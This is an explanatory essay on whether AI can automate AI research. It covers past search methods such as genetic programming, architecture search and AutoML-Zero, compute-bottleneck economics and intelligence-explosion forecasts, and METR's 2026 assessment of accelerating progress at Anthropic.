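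An AI proposal unlike anything people have published might be original, so Zhong and colleagues asked experts to rate proposals and papers without knowing which were which. The AI proposals trailed the papers most in expected success, and those with no human counterpart did worst. This is evidence against the idea that the models were finding good directions that people had missed. The comparison favors the papers, though, because researchers usually drop ideas that fail before publishing, and nobody had tried the models' proposals.

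So models can probably learn tactical judgment like other skills, and they are already learning it. The case that they can learn strategic judgment is much weaker, and it would be hard to train them in it using IdeaTaste. A model trained to match next year's papers would learn to predict what researchers will do, and it would lose points for a good question that none of them had thought of.

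## What search cost before language models

Good judgment about what to try is most useful when each trial takes a lot of resources. Before language models, researchers mostly used computing power to make up for the lack of such judgment. John Koza's *Human-competitive results produced by genetic programming* (2010) gives an unusually clear record of what that power achieved, listing the computers his group used from 1987 to 2002 and what genetic programming produced on each.

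### One step for every tenfold increase

| System | Years | Power relative to the first | Human-competitive results | What was new |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One LISP machine | 1987–1994 | 1 | 0 | Toy problems |
| 64-node Transtech | 1994–1997 | 9 | 2 | Human-competitive results unrelated to patents |
| 64-node Parsytec | 1995–2000 | 204 | 12 | Inventions patented in the 20th century |
| 70-node Alpha | 1999–2001 | 1,481 | 2 | Circuits designed together with their physical layout |
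| 1,000-node Pentium II | 2000–2002 | 13,900 | 12 | Six inventions patented in 2000 and 2001 |
| The same, in month-long runs | 2002 | about 130,000 | – | Two patentable new inventions |

The two new inventions were controllers, devices that hold a machine at a set speed or temperature. They came from a run that took 28.8 days, while a typical run took three or four. Progress could be quick once the computer was in place. MIT Technology Review's *Origin of the Patents* (2001) quotes Koza as saying that his group had not reproduced any very recent patents five months earlier, but had now reproduced two.

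In this record, each roughly tenfold increase in computing power brought one new kind of result. The cost model predicts this pattern if each extra part in a design divides *p* by a similar factor. Koza assumed that computing power doubles every 18 months, so a tenfold increase takes about five years. At that rate, a group with a fixed budget would get a new kind of result about every five years, and getting the next one immediately would cost ten times as much.

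But this isn't a clean measure of the returns to computing, because the group was also improving its methods and could take on harder problems as its machines got faster. Most of the computing time went into simulating the candidates, so some of the extra power may have gone into slower simulations rather than more trials. The Pentium cluster was also 68 times as powerful as the Parsytec machine, yet each produced 12 results. The later results probably needed fast machines, but we can't conclude that speed alone was enough.

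Koza expected computers to keep getting faster, so that a run that took 80 hours would take 48 minutes a decade later, and he predicted a growing flow of more intricate designs. This didn't happen for general programs. Even in 2025, PushGP never produced a program that could reverse the long words in a sentence. Simulators can score a mediocre circuit or lens above a bad one, and extra computing helps much more when the search has such differences in score to guide it.

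### Evolution's computing bill

Biological evolution is the only blind search known to have produced general intelligence, so the amount of computation it used is a natural benchmark for such searches. Ajeya Cotra's 2020 report on forecasting AI with biological anchors estimated that amount at about 10⁴¹ arithmetic operations. The estimate takes a guess at how much computation all the nervous systems alive at one time do each second and multiplies it over roughly a billion years.

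Koza's month-long run used about 9 × 10¹⁷ processor cycles. If we count a cycle as one operation, evolution performed about 10²³ times as many operations, and computing power that doubled every 18 months would take about 115 years to grow by that factor. So genetic programming's failure to write large programs is weak evidence against blind search in principle, because nobody has run a blind search at anything like evolution's scale.

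The estimate doesn't establish how much computing a designer would need. Evolution was not a search for intelligence, and most of those nervous systems belonged to tiny animals, so a search with a suitable score might need far less. It might also need more, because the figure leaves out the bodies and environments that scored every candidate. Evolution needed no computing for this, whereas Koza's simulators used most of his computing time. We could also only make the estimate on a planet where evolution had produced intelligence, so we can't infer from one success how often the same amount of computing would be enough.

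### A network that designs networks

Neural architecture search was the first large attempt to automate the design of machine-learning models, and each trial required training a network. In *Neural Architecture Search with Reinforcement Learning*, Zoph and Le (2016) used one neural network, the controller, to design others. For each layer of an image classifier, the controller chose the size and number of filters, which are small pattern detectors that slide across the image. It could also connect the layer to any earlier one.

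The system built each network, trained it on 45,000 images from CIFAR-10 and measured its accuracy on 5,000 others. The cube of that accuracy was the controller's reward, *R*. Reinforcement learning then adjusted the controller in proportion to *R* − *b*, where *b* is a running average for earlier networks. This made choices that led to an above-average network more likely and other choices less likely.

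Zoph and Le trained 12,800 networks, 800 at a time, on 800 GPUs. *Learning Transferable Architectures for Scalable Image Recognition* (Zoph, Vasudevan and colleagues, 2017) later reported that the search took 28 days. That is 22,400 GPU-days, or 42 GPU-hours per network. A 2023 survey, *Neural Architecture Search*, gives two weeks instead, which would halve both figures.

The best design misclassified 4.47% of the test images, and 3.65% after Zoph and Le widened every layer. The best human-designed network in their comparison misclassified 3.46%. The search had nearly matched the experts without an existing architecture to copy, though people had already narrowed its choices. In the search that produced the best design, for example, they fixed the positions of two layers that shrink the image and had the controller design the others in blocks of three.

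Searching directly on ImageNet, a collection of over a million larger images, would have taken far more computation. Zoph and colleagues therefore searched on CIFAR-10 for a small module, called a cell, and built their ImageNet networks by stacking copies of it. People fixed the stacking pattern and chose the 13 operations a cell could contain from those common in published networks. The search took 500 GPUs four days. CIFAR-10 worked well as a proxy, since the resulting network, NASNet, classified 82.7% of ImageNet images correctly, 1.2 points better than the best published human design. An unpublished human design had also reached 82.7%, but needed far more computation per image.

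Real, Aggarwal and colleagues (2018), in *Regularized Evolution for Image Classifier Architecture Search*, used evolution to search for the same kind of cell. They kept a population of 100 trained networks. In each round they drew 25 at random, copied the design of the most accurate one, usually with one random change to an operation or a connection, and trained the copy. They then removed the oldest network rather than the worst. A network that scored well because of a lucky training run therefore didn't last long, and its design survived only if its descendants also scored well.

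This search trained 20,000 networks on 450 GPUs in about seven days, or nearly four GPU-hours per network. Real and colleagues then enlarged its best design, AmoebaNet-A, which set an ImageNet accuracy record of 83.9%. They also ran evolution, the controller and random search five times each. Evolution led early on, but its final networks were about as accurate as the controller's. Both methods beat random search.

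### A thousand times cheaper

All of these searches trained thousands of networks, recorded their accuracy and discarded their weights, the values that training adjusts. *Efficient Neural Architecture Search via Parameter Sharing* (Pham, Guan and colleagues, 2018) introduced ENAS, a method that reuses the weights. ENAS sets up one large graph that contains every candidate network. Each operation in the graph has its own weights, which are shared by every candidate that includes the operation.

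ENAS alternates between training the shared weights on networks that the controller proposes and training the controller with those weights frozen. While training the controller, it tests each candidate quickly with the shared weights instead of training each one separately. At the end, ENAS picks the best of several candidates and trains it from scratch. The search took less than 16 hours on one GPU, which Pham and colleagues put at less than a thousandth of the computation used by the earlier method.

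Sharing weights saves compute but makes the scores less reliable. Weights used by many networks may suit none of them well, and *Understanding Neural Architecture Search Techniques* (2019) points out that sharing keeps any single architecture from reaching its best performance. A design can therefore score well because it works well with the shared weights, then do worse than a rival when each has its own weights.

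### Random search catches up

In *Random Search and Reproducibility for Neural Architecture Search*, Li and Talwalkar (2019) examined how much the search strategy contributed to these methods' results. They tested a version of random search that trains many random designs briefly, gives the best quarter four times as much training, and repeats. They also tested random search with weight sharing. The table compares their results on CIFAR-10 with published results, including those from DARTS, a leading method that shares weights and adjusts the architecture gradually during training.

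| Method | Search cost in GPU-days | Test error |
|---|---|---|
| NASNet-A | 2,000 | 2.65% |
| AmoebaNet-B, a sister of AmoebaNet-A | 3,150 | 2.55% |
| ENAS | 0.5 | 2.89% (best run) |
| DARTS | 5 | 2.76% |
| Random search with early stopping | 9 | 3.03% |
| Random search with shared weights | 9.7 | 2.85% |

The methods ran on different GPUs, so their GPU times are only roughly comparable. But random search came within half a percentage point of the method in the table that used the most GPU time, with about a three-hundredth as much. Earlier papers had made random search look worse by giving it very few tries, in some cases just one, while the early-stopping version tried over 700 designs.

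On Penn Treebank, a small test of language modelling, random search with shared weights slightly beat DARTS, with a perplexity of 55.5 compared with 55.7. Perplexity is roughly the number of plausible next words a model has to choose between, so lower is better. A second run of random search with different seeds reached only 56.5, and a hand-designed network had already reached 54.4.

Li and Talwalkar also checked 12 recent architecture search papers from leading conferences and found that none supplied everything needed to reproduce its results exactly. Because the differences were this small and most papers reported a single search, a lucky random seed could easily have looked like a better method.

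In *NAS evaluation is frustratingly hard*, Yang, Esperança and Carlucci (2019) made a broader comparison of eight methods on five image datasets. For each method, they picked eight random designs from the set it searched and trained them in exactly the same way as the designs it found. The designs found by search did worse than the random ones in 13 of the 40 comparisons. On CIFAR-10, the largest gain over random designs was 0.69 percentage points.

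How they trained the networks mattered much more. Adding known training techniques, training for longer and widening the layers raised the accuracy of random designs by over three points. The best random design then reached 98.15%, only a quarter of a point below the record. Similarly, cutout, a technique that hides part of each training image, reduced a small NASNet's error from 3.41% to 2.65%. People invented cutout, and it helped about as much as architecture search had over many papers.

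Yang and colleagues trained 214 random designs from the set that DARTS searches. The average accuracy was 97.03%, the worst 96.18% and the best 97.56%. When they replaced the available operations with deliberately poorer ones, the results shifted by only 0.18 points. People had built so much knowledge into the cell structure that almost any way of filling it in worked. In the cost model, *p* was high for finding a good network, but finding a better one would gain little.

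### Starting from arithmetic

If hand-built search spaces left little to discover, an obvious response was to remove them. *AutoML-Zero* (Real, Liang and colleagues, 2020) evolved whole learning algorithms from 65 mathematical operations, most of them known to a high-school student. Each candidate program had one part to set up its memory, one to make predictions and one to learn from the correct answers. The programs started empty. Mutations added or removed an instruction, changed what an existing instruction worked on, or randomized a whole part.

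In a space this open, good algorithms could be as rare as one in 10¹², even for a trivial task. To test that many programs, Real and colleagues reduced images from 3,072 numbers to between 8 and 256, limited the task to telling two classes apart, and skipped programs that behaved like ones already tested. Each processor core could then test 2,000 to 10,000 programs a second. With 100 to 1,000 cores running for five days, a search could cover between about 10¹¹ and 4 × 10¹² programs.

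The search rediscovered a two-layer neural network trained by backpropagation, the standard method for working out how to change each weight to reduce the error. Further runs improved on this network with techniques such as averaging the weights over time. When there was little training data, the search evolved something like dropout, which adds noise to keep a network from memorizing examples. The gains carried over to full-sized images and to other datasets.

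This is remarkable for random edits to an empty program, and it shows that evolution could invent more than architecture search had shown. But people already knew the techniques, and the algorithms were far simpler than a modern image classifier. If each of the 10¹² candidates had needed four GPU-hours, as an AmoebaNet trial did, the search would have taken that project's 450 GPUs about a million years.

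The Lion optimizer came from a search between these extremes. *Symbolic Discovery of Optimization Algorithms* (2023) describes the search, which looked for programs that update a network's weights and took about 3,000 days of processor time on Google's TPU chips. For each weight, Lion mixes the current gradient *g* (how the error changes with that weight) with *m*, a running average of past gradients. It then looks only at the sign:

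change in weight = −η × sign(β*m* + (1 − β)*g*).

Here η is the step size and β sets the mix. Every weight moves by the same amount, up or down. *Gradient Descent Algorithm Survey* (2025) notes that this needs less memory than the usual Adam family of optimizers, which also keep a running average of squared gradients. For a model with a billion weights, at four bytes each, the difference is 4 gigabytes.

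Lion is probably the most useful product of this line of work. It is short enough to read, and it matched or beat Adam on several large tasks in vision and language. The search ran on small tasks, and its designers named the large gap between those and the target tasks as one of the main difficulties. They dealt with it partly by testing the best candidates on progressively larger tasks. *Navigating LLM Valley* (2026), a review of optimizers for language models, still recommends checking optimizers found by search especially carefully, across model sizes and training set-ups.

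### Improvements that stay where people found them

A proxy can mislead a search when training is too short or the test network is too small. In Li and Talwalkar's rerun of DARTS, the best of four designs after 100 passes through the data was the worst after 600. When Yang and colleagues trained 32 designs at two depths, some moved by as many as 18 places in the ranking. The two rankings agreed on the better design in about 77% of pairs, compared with the 50% expected by chance.

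Much of that disagreement may be noise. Training 32 designs twice at the same depth with different seeds produced rankings that agreed only 74% of the time. The designs were so similar that even a full-sized test couldn't rank them reliably. Using designs that differed more would have helped more than improving the proxies.

Changes that people designed give a clearer sign of the problem. Researchers had published many changes meant to improve the Transformer, the architecture behind nearly all large language models. In a 2021 study, *Do Transformer Modifications Transfer Across Implementations and Applications?*, Narang and colleagues rebuilt many of them in one shared codebase, tested them on a range of language tasks, and found that most gave no meaningful improvement.

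Most of the changes that did help were small, such as a different activation function, or made the model larger or slower. Others had been developed in the codebase that the study used. Narang and colleagues suspected that many published gains depended on details of the original implementation. Some modifications may have failed only because they needed their own training settings, but a change that works only after careful retuning is less useful to other researchers.

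An automated search is more exposed to this problem than a human researcher. It makes thousands of comparisons in a single set-up and keeps whatever scores best there, including changes that only suit that codebase, dataset or length of training. A person may at least have a reason to expect an idea to work elsewhere. NASNet and Lion did transfer, so the problem isn't universal, but they became well known because they transferred.

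### Which limit mattered most

A shortage of computing power is the easiest explanation to test for why architecture search stalled, because weight sharing quickly cut the computation a search needed by a factor of about a thousand. The results suggest that computing power wasn't the main obstacle. Weight-sharing methods were roughly as accurate as the earlier ones, and random search did about as well as weight sharing. If computing power had been the main obstacle, accuracy should have jumped as researchers used the saved computation to run larger searches.

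The search space explains most of this. Among the 214 random designs, choosing the best design instead of an average one would have gained about half a point, while better training gained over three. Rarer designs in the same space may be better, but the search methods rarely found them. More computing power or a perfect proxy would have helped only within that narrow range.

The proxy mattered less for the small gains on CIFAR-10, where the final test used the same kind of images as the search. It mattered more when researchers searched wider spaces or tried to improve larger models, because they always had to rely on smaller, less representative trials. That reliance is the main reason to doubt that a thousand accepted changes to a small model would add up to a much better large one.

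Limited computing power was still the reason researchers accepted both compromises. With blind proposals, they could run a few thousand realistic trials in a narrow space or a trillion tiny ones in an open space, but not realistic trials in an open space. Koza partly avoided this choice because circuit simulators were fairly fast and fairly accurate, so faster computers kept helping.

Better proposals make the choice easier by raising *p* in an open space, as in AlphaEvolve, but they don't remove it. *OPTScientist* (2026), which has several AI agents design optimizers, describes much the same tradeoff. Unrestricted code is often invalid or fragile, while narrow spaces yield only variants of known methods. Its compromise is a small programming language, still designed by people, that can express several families of optimizers but strictly limits which operations can be combined.

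## Whether compute limits automated AI research

Even if an AI system could do everything a human AI researcher does, and a laboratory could run millions of copies for almost nothing, their ideas would still need testing in training runs, which take chips and time. Laboratories already use far more compute on such tests than on training the models they release. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that experiments took 90% of the compute OpenAI used for research and development in 2024, and final training runs took the other 10%.

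In the cost model, better thinking raises *p*, but *p* can't exceed 1. Ning and colleagues' agents found an improvement in about one trial in 27, so perfect judgment on those tasks would at best reduce the trials needed per improvement from about 27 to one. Perfect researchers might also find larger improvements or design trials that use less compute. But if ideas need trials and compute is fixed, it isn't obvious that more thinking can keep speeding research up.

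### A ceiling on the pace

Economists describe this kind of limit with a production function, a formula that gives the output from a set of inputs:

*Y* = [*aKʳ* + (1 − *a*)*Lʳ*]^(1/*r*)

Here *Y* is the pace of software progress, *K* is the compute available for experiments, *L* is research labour (human or AI), and *a* is the weight of compute. The number *r* determines how well compute and labour can replace each other. If labour became 1% more expensive relative to compute, a laboratory minimising its costs would raise its ratio of compute to labour by 1/(1 − *r*)%. The value 1/(1 − *r*) is called the elasticity of substitution.

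With *a* = 0.5 and *K* fixed at 1, *Y* is 1 when *L* = 1, and how far it rises as *L* grows depends on *r*. If *r* is negative, *Lʳ* shrinks towards zero and *Y* approaches 0.5^(1/*r*), which is 2 when *r* = −1 and 16 when *r* = −0.25. In the second case, even an unlimited supply of researchers would make progress only 16 times as fast. If *r* is positive, *Lʳ* and *Y* both grow without limit. At *r* = 0 the formula becomes the square root of *K* × *L*, so *Y* still has no limit, but doubling the pace takes four times the labour.

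| *r* | Elasticity of substitution | Pace with 100 times the labour | Pace with a million times the labour | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0.5 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2 |
| −0.4 | 0.7 | 3.9 | 5.6 | 5.7 |
| −0.25 | 0.8 | 5.3 | 14 | 16 |
| −0.1 | 0.9 | 7.7 | 109 | 1,024 |
| 0 | 1 | 10 | 1,000 | None |
| 0.5 | 2 | 30 | 250,500 | None |

The rows for *r* from −0.4 to 0 differ by less than a factor of three with 100 times the labour, but by a factor of almost 200 with a million times the labour. So people who disagree about *r* could agree that automation would speed research up several times over, and disagree only about what happens after that.

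Most estimates of *r* come from other industries. One study of US manufacturing found an elasticity of 0.7, which gives the table's ceiling of 5.7. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), a research note from Forethought, a group that studies the transition to advanced AI, reports that estimates of *r* in the economics literature range from −1.2 to −0.15. Those values give ceilings between about 2 and 100. But the ratio of labour to capital in such studies often varies only about twofold, and nobody has tested the formula on anything close to a millionfold change.

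The ceiling also depends on *a*, which gets less attention. At the starting point, 1% more compute raises the pace by *a*%, and a laboratory that divides its budget well will spend about a fraction *a* of it on compute. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that researchers' salaries made up about a third of the cost of training models. If compute accounts for the other two thirds, the ceiling for *r* = −0.25 falls from 16 to 5.

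### Four laboratories and two answers

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure how well compute and researchers substitute for each other in AI research. Their data cover DeepMind from 2014 to 2024, OpenAI from 2016, Anthropic from 2022 and DeepSeek from 2023, with 27 observations that each cover one laboratory in one year. Compute became much cheaper relative to researchers over this period. The ratio of compute to researchers should therefore have risen sharply if the two are good substitutes, and much less if each is of little use without the other.

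On this test, the elasticity was 2.58. That corresponds to an *r* of about 0.6, so compute would put no ceiling on progress.

Whitfill and Wu then considered the case where a laboratory can learn only from experiments nearly as large as its biggest model. The relevant input is then the number of such experiments it can run, which is its research compute divided by the compute for a full training run. The largest models grew so quickly that each of these experiments became more expensive even though compute became cheaper. With this input, the estimated elasticity was −0.10. A negative value is impossible in their model, but the estimate was statistically indistinguishable from zero. If the elasticity is zero, labour and experiments are useful only in fixed proportions, so even a million extra researchers would not speed up research without more experiments.

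There is some reason to prefer the second version. If raw compute were the right input, adding the size of training runs to the analysis should not have changed the estimate, but it reversed the result. However, the second version relies more on the weakest data. Whitfill and Wu had no direct figures for research compute. They took a press report that OpenAI had spent a third as much on research compute as on training compute in 2024, and applied that ratio to every laboratory in every year. This assumes that the number of frontier experiments is constant, although the second version uses that number as its input. The ratio is also in doubt, since the estimate that experiments took 90% of OpenAI's compute implies a ratio nearer nine to one. The two figures probably rest on different definitions of research and training.

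The first answer is also uncertain. When Whitfill and Wu calculated compute prices another way, the elasticity dropped from 2.58 to 0.89. An elasticity of 0.89 implies a ceiling of over 300 if *a* = 0.5, but it is too close to 1 for the data to show whether there is a ceiling. They also had to fill in many of the wages from job advertisements and salary websites, and they assumed that all researchers are equally able.

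A few more years of the same data would probably not settle this, because headcounts, prices and model sizes tend to move together. Ho and Whitfill argue in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* for testing the question directly. A laboratory could give teams randomly chosen amounts of labour and compute and see how much progress each team makes. Cunningham and colleagues suggest varying AI labour instead of human labour, which would cost less.

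### When better software does the research

A high ceiling would allow fast progress, but progress might not keep accelerating. *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson, 2025) defines the returns to software research as the number of times software efficiency doubles when total research effort to date doubles.

Suppose AI does all the research, and doubling software efficiency lets the same chips run twice as many AI researchers. If the returns are 2, total effort has to grow by a factor of 1.41 for each doubling of efficiency, so each doubling takes 1.41 times as much work as the one before. Twice as many researchers do that work, so it takes only 71% as long. If the returns are 0.5, each doubling takes four times as much work as the last and twice as long. If the returns are exactly 1, the time per doubling stays the same, so progress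 accelerates by itself only if the returns are above 1.

This calculation leaves out compute. If *r* = 0 and *a* = 0.5, doubling the number of researchers multiplies research effort by only 1.41, so an explosion requires returns above 2. If *r* is negative and compute stays fixed, research effort approaches a ceiling and the acceleration dies out, unless each advance makes the next one so much easier that even constant effort produces an explosion. Whitfill and Wu find that implausible, because a constant number of human researchers could then have caused an explosion without AI.

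To estimate the returns, researchers can divide the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency by the growth rate of research effort. Cunningham and colleagues take both to be about threefold a year, which puts the returns at 1, exactly on the border. But they also list an estimate of tenfold a year for efficiency, covering all of training, which would put the returns at 2.1. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) points out that the historical record behind such estimates comes from years when compute was growing rapidly, so some of the gains attributed to software may have needed the extra compute.

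### Making the same chips go further

One of Forethought's arguments against a tight limit is that research needs experiments rather than chips. If algorithms become twice as efficient, a laboratory can run twice as many experiments at a given level of capability on the same hardware. *K* then grows with *L*, and the limit rises.

Compute may still limit automated AI research if experiments have to keep up with the best models. A more efficient algorithm makes the experiments stronger, but it also makes the largest model stronger, so a laboratory can still run only the same number of experiments near the frontier. Forethought counters that the number of such experiments the world's compute could support has fallen over the past ten years, because the largest training runs grew faster than the total stock of AI compute, yet algorithmic progress did not slow down. A laboratory could also stop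 enlarging its biggest model for a while and, as algorithms improve, study a model of fixed capability with less and less compute.

Experiments might not need to be near frontier scale. If a run one-thousandth the size gives reliable results, the same compute allows 1,000 times as many runs. AI researchers with plenty of time to think could also stop bad runs early or design each run to answer several questions. Manufacturers have no real equivalent of these options, so there is good reason to doubt that a factory's elasticity applies to AI research.

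Progress depends on researchers' skill as well as their number. Forethought cites a survey in which eight AI researchers guessed how much faster progress would be if everyone at a laboratory were as good as its best employee instead of its median one. Their median guess was six times faster. If that is right, a ceiling of 5.7 is too low, since a laboratory could pass it just by hiring better people. But eight guesses are weak evidence, and a sceptic can reply that they are too high.

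Forethought concludes that *r* is probably between −0.2 and 0, so compute would matter little at first and much more later on. Forethought argues at length against the compute objection, but it tentatively gives only a 10–40% chance that software alone could make training at least 100,000 times more efficient in under a year.

### Gains that need scale

*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson et al., 2025) offers a different explanation of why algorithms kept improving while frontier experiments became scarcer. An earlier study had estimated that language-model training became 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. To find out which inventions were responsible, Gundlach and colleagues replaced the newer components of a small modern Transformer with older ones and measured how much more compute it needed to reach the same loss.

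Most of the components improved efficiency by less than a factor of two. Together with the move to the Transformer, they improved efficiency by a factor of 7.9 over the LSTM, the type of network that language models commonly used before. Multiplying the separate gains would give a factor of 21.7, so the improvements partly duplicate one another.

The Transformer's advantage over the LSTM also grew with scale. It was about eightfold when both networks had to reach an easy target, 29-fold for a harder target, and 352-fold when extrapolated to 2023 training budgets. A better rule for dividing compute between a larger model and more training text gave a further 3.7-fold gain at that scale. Together, these two changes made up 88%, on a logarithmic scale, of the 3,360-fold total gain that Gundlach and colleagues could explain.

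This is a long extrapolation, since the largest network in the experiments had 29 million parameters. Better tuning might have helped the LSTM, and the experiments did not cover improvements in training data or anything invented after 2023. Raising or lowering the difference in scaling by 25% still left the two changes responsible for most of the gain. The exact multipliers could easily be wrong, but the advantage did grow within the measured range.

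If the largest gains depend on scale, small experiments may miss them. Suppose a new method's advantage over the standard method doubles with every tenfold increase in compute, and the new method is 20 times as efficient in the largest runs. In a run a millionth of that size, it would need about three times as much compute as the standard method, and a loop like autoresearch would discard it. Architecture search often misranked designs because of noise, but here a small test would misrank the methods even without noise. Josephson's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* reports a similar pattern, finding that the improvements that help most at scale also take the most compute to find and confirm.

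A laboratory could run the small experiments at several sizes and extrapolate the trend, as Gundlach and colleagues did. This would identify a method whose advantage grows steadily with size, but not one that works only beyond the sizes tested. A laboratory with fixed compute couldn't get the full benefit of such a method even after finding it.

Cunningham and colleagues raise another possibility, that researchers found algorithms suited to large scale because they expected to have more compute every year. An AI system with fixed compute would have a reason to look for algorithms that make better use of small training runs, and there may be many that nobody has looked for. This is plausible, since academic groups with little compute already do some work of this kind. But it would make the historical rate of progress a poor guide to what such a search would find.

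### Many researchers at once

Even unlimited chips wouldn't remove every delay. Trammell points out in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* (Epoch AI, 2026) that two factories make twice as many robots as one, but two research teams that do the same work produce only one set of ideas. Extra researchers help only if they can divide the work into different useful parts, do them at the same time and combine the results.

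Some research steps have to wait for others. If a project needs five rounds of experiments, each designed from the results of the last, and each round takes a week, the project takes five weeks however many researchers join. Even a laboratory with a great many chips couldn't avoid the wait by running every possible experiment at once, because there are far too many. A model with ten trillion values would have 2 to the power of ten trillion possible versions even if each value could only be 0 or 1.

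The researchers also have to avoid repeating one another's work. AI agents share code and results more easily than people do, and new copies don't need years of training, so Trammell expects automation to cause a large one-time increase in the number of researchers who can usefully work together. But copies of one model tend to produce similar ideas, and he suggests that a hundred Einsteins might have advanced quantum mechanics more slowly than an Einstein and a Bohr.

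Whether this prevents an explosion depends on how quickly the tools for coordinating research improve. If they improve as fast as the number of AI researchers grows, the usual forecasts stand. If they improve more slowly, but still faster than the technology as a whole, an explosion comes later. If they improve only fast enough to support ordinary exponential growth, automation may raise the growth rate once without making it climb indefinitely. Nobody has measured which case holds. Trammell proposes giving larger and larger groups of agents the same problem for a fixed period and recording when extra agents stop helping.

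A similar limit applies when people keep part of the work. If a share *h* of the work stays at human speed and AI makes the rest *s* times as fast, the whole job takes *h* + (1 − *h*)/*s* of its original time. The total speed-up can't exceed 1/*h*, however large *s* becomes. If people keep 10% of the work, research can become at most ten times as fast. The production function gives the same speed-up when *r* = −1 and *h* replaces *a*.

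Once AI is fast, reducing the human share helps much more than making AI faster still. With *h* = 10% and *s* = 100, research is 9.2 times as fast as before. Doubling *s* raises this only to 9.6, while halving *h* raises it to 16.8. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) presents a model of AI research in which better technology both increases the work AI does per unit of compute and shrinks the share of tasks that only people can do. A forecast that treats *h* as a constant therefore underestimates the speedup if AI keeps learning new tasks. But the last few per cent of the work may be the hardest to automate if it consists of research judgment that nobody knows how to score.

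The rule applies to any slow part of the work, including waiting for a training run. It also applies to the product: if a system needs two processes and AI improves only one, the other soon limits further gains. Cunningham and colleagues call the result a growth spurt, because progress speeds up while the easy part improves and then slows. Some parts also have little room to improve. For example, a routine that already uses half of a chip's capacity can become at most twice as fast.

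### How strong the feedback is

Cunningham and colleagues combine these effects into one condition. AI progress sustains its own acceleration if each improvement in AI raises research productivity enough to make the next one come faster. They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which merges many benchmarks into one scale. In past data, multiplying training compute by 2.7 raised a model's score by about 6.5 points, and they assume an equal gain in algorithmic efficiency does the same. If the returns to research are 1, each point has to raise research productivity by 1/6.5, or about 15%, to meet the condition.

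The actual gain per point seems to have been below this threshold. Engineers at Anthropic reported that AI had made them four times as productive while the company's best score rose by 16 points, which works out at 9% a point. Cunningham and colleagues think the engineers overestimated the gain, but also that the effect of each point has been growing. On these numbers, AI progress does not yet sustain its own acceleration. But the threshold depends on an uncertain estimate of returns. If algorithmic efficiency grows tenfold a year instead of threefold, the threshold falls to about 7%, and 9% would be enough.

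They also cite a METR test in which agents tried to speed up the training of a small language model. The agents found improvements cheaply at first, but their progress roughly levelled off after a few thousand dollars per run. Spending on human labour kept bringing gains for longer. This supports the view that agents soon use up the easy improvements, at least on that task.

Whitfill and Cunningham, who wrote the paper with seven others, summed up the evidence in a note for METR. They list several things that could make an acceleration fizzle out, including shortages of data, training compute and experiments, or AI improving only certain algorithms or only its skill at research. They don't find the evidence for any of these overwhelming, and they can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration. They describe their calibration as "very loose and meant to be a first draft".

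## How much faster research has become, and how forecasters read it

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) puts Anthropic's progress at about twice its earlier pace, mostly because of AI. This is the most direct evidence so far that AI agents have not already used up the easy improvements. If they had, laboratories would be handing them more and more work without getting any faster.

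### Eleven weeks inside Anthropic

METR had the equivalent of 2.5 full-time staff working inside Anthropic from mid-August to late October. The team held about 15 interviews and reviewed internal data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and the use of AI, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR took no payment, though Anthropic supplied free AI use. One team member declined a job offer from Anthropic, and a colleague reviewed that person's work.

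Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information, and METR reports that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR found most informative, including estimates of algorithmic progress and details of bottlenecks. Anthropic says such information could speed up other developers. That reason is plausible, but the removals leave readers relying on METR's judgment for the most important points.

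The main public evidence is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. METR found that the models' scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. *dprkay's Shortform* (2026) puts the recent trend on METR's graph at 29 points a year, which makes the earlier one about 15.

The choice of method affects the estimate as much as statistical noise does. Other ways of analyzing the benchmarks gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers gave 1.4. METR says this last figure may be lower because the index understated Anthropic's earlier progress, which would exaggerate the acceleration, or because Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than other developers do. METR would not be surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3.

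The length of task that AI models can reliably complete is also growing faster. Anthropic notes that it has been doubling about every four months, 1.75 times as fast as the earlier rate of every seven months. But these tasks have clear answers, as do most of the benchmarks in the index, so neither measure covers work that nobody knows how to score.

### One jump or a faster climb

Some of the acceleration could come from a single unusually good model. In April 2026 Anthropic introduced Mythos Preview, the first of a model family above its Opus line. Suppose scores normally rise 15 points a year, but one model adds an extra 10 halfway through the year. A straight line fitted to evenly spaced scores from that year would rise 30 points, double the usual rate. The following year, the rate would drop back to 15.

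Mowshowitz (2026) concedes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the public models alone could fit that explanation. But METR also had scores for unreleased models, and including them raised the estimate from about 1.7 to 1.9. When dprkay refitted the graph, a jump at Mythos followed by a slope 1.63 times the earlier one matched the data quite well. So some acceleration probably remains after allowing for the jump, but a few models released or tested over several months can't show exactly how much.

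METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the change, and industry-wide figures fit this. *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* finds that the computing power of AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, after a surge in 2023.

Other causes are harder to exclude. *State of play of AI progress*, a post in AI researcher Nathan Lambert's newsletter, Interconnects, described industrial competition as probably the biggest driver of progress in 2025. METR thinks factors other than AI influenced the acceleration late that year, and it attributes perhaps 80% of the current acceleration to AI. If the pace rose from 1 to 1.9, AI would account for 0.72 of the 0.9 increase, enough by itself to raise the pace to about 1.7. But METR calls the 80% figure substantially uncertain, and Anthropic redacted the reasons for it.

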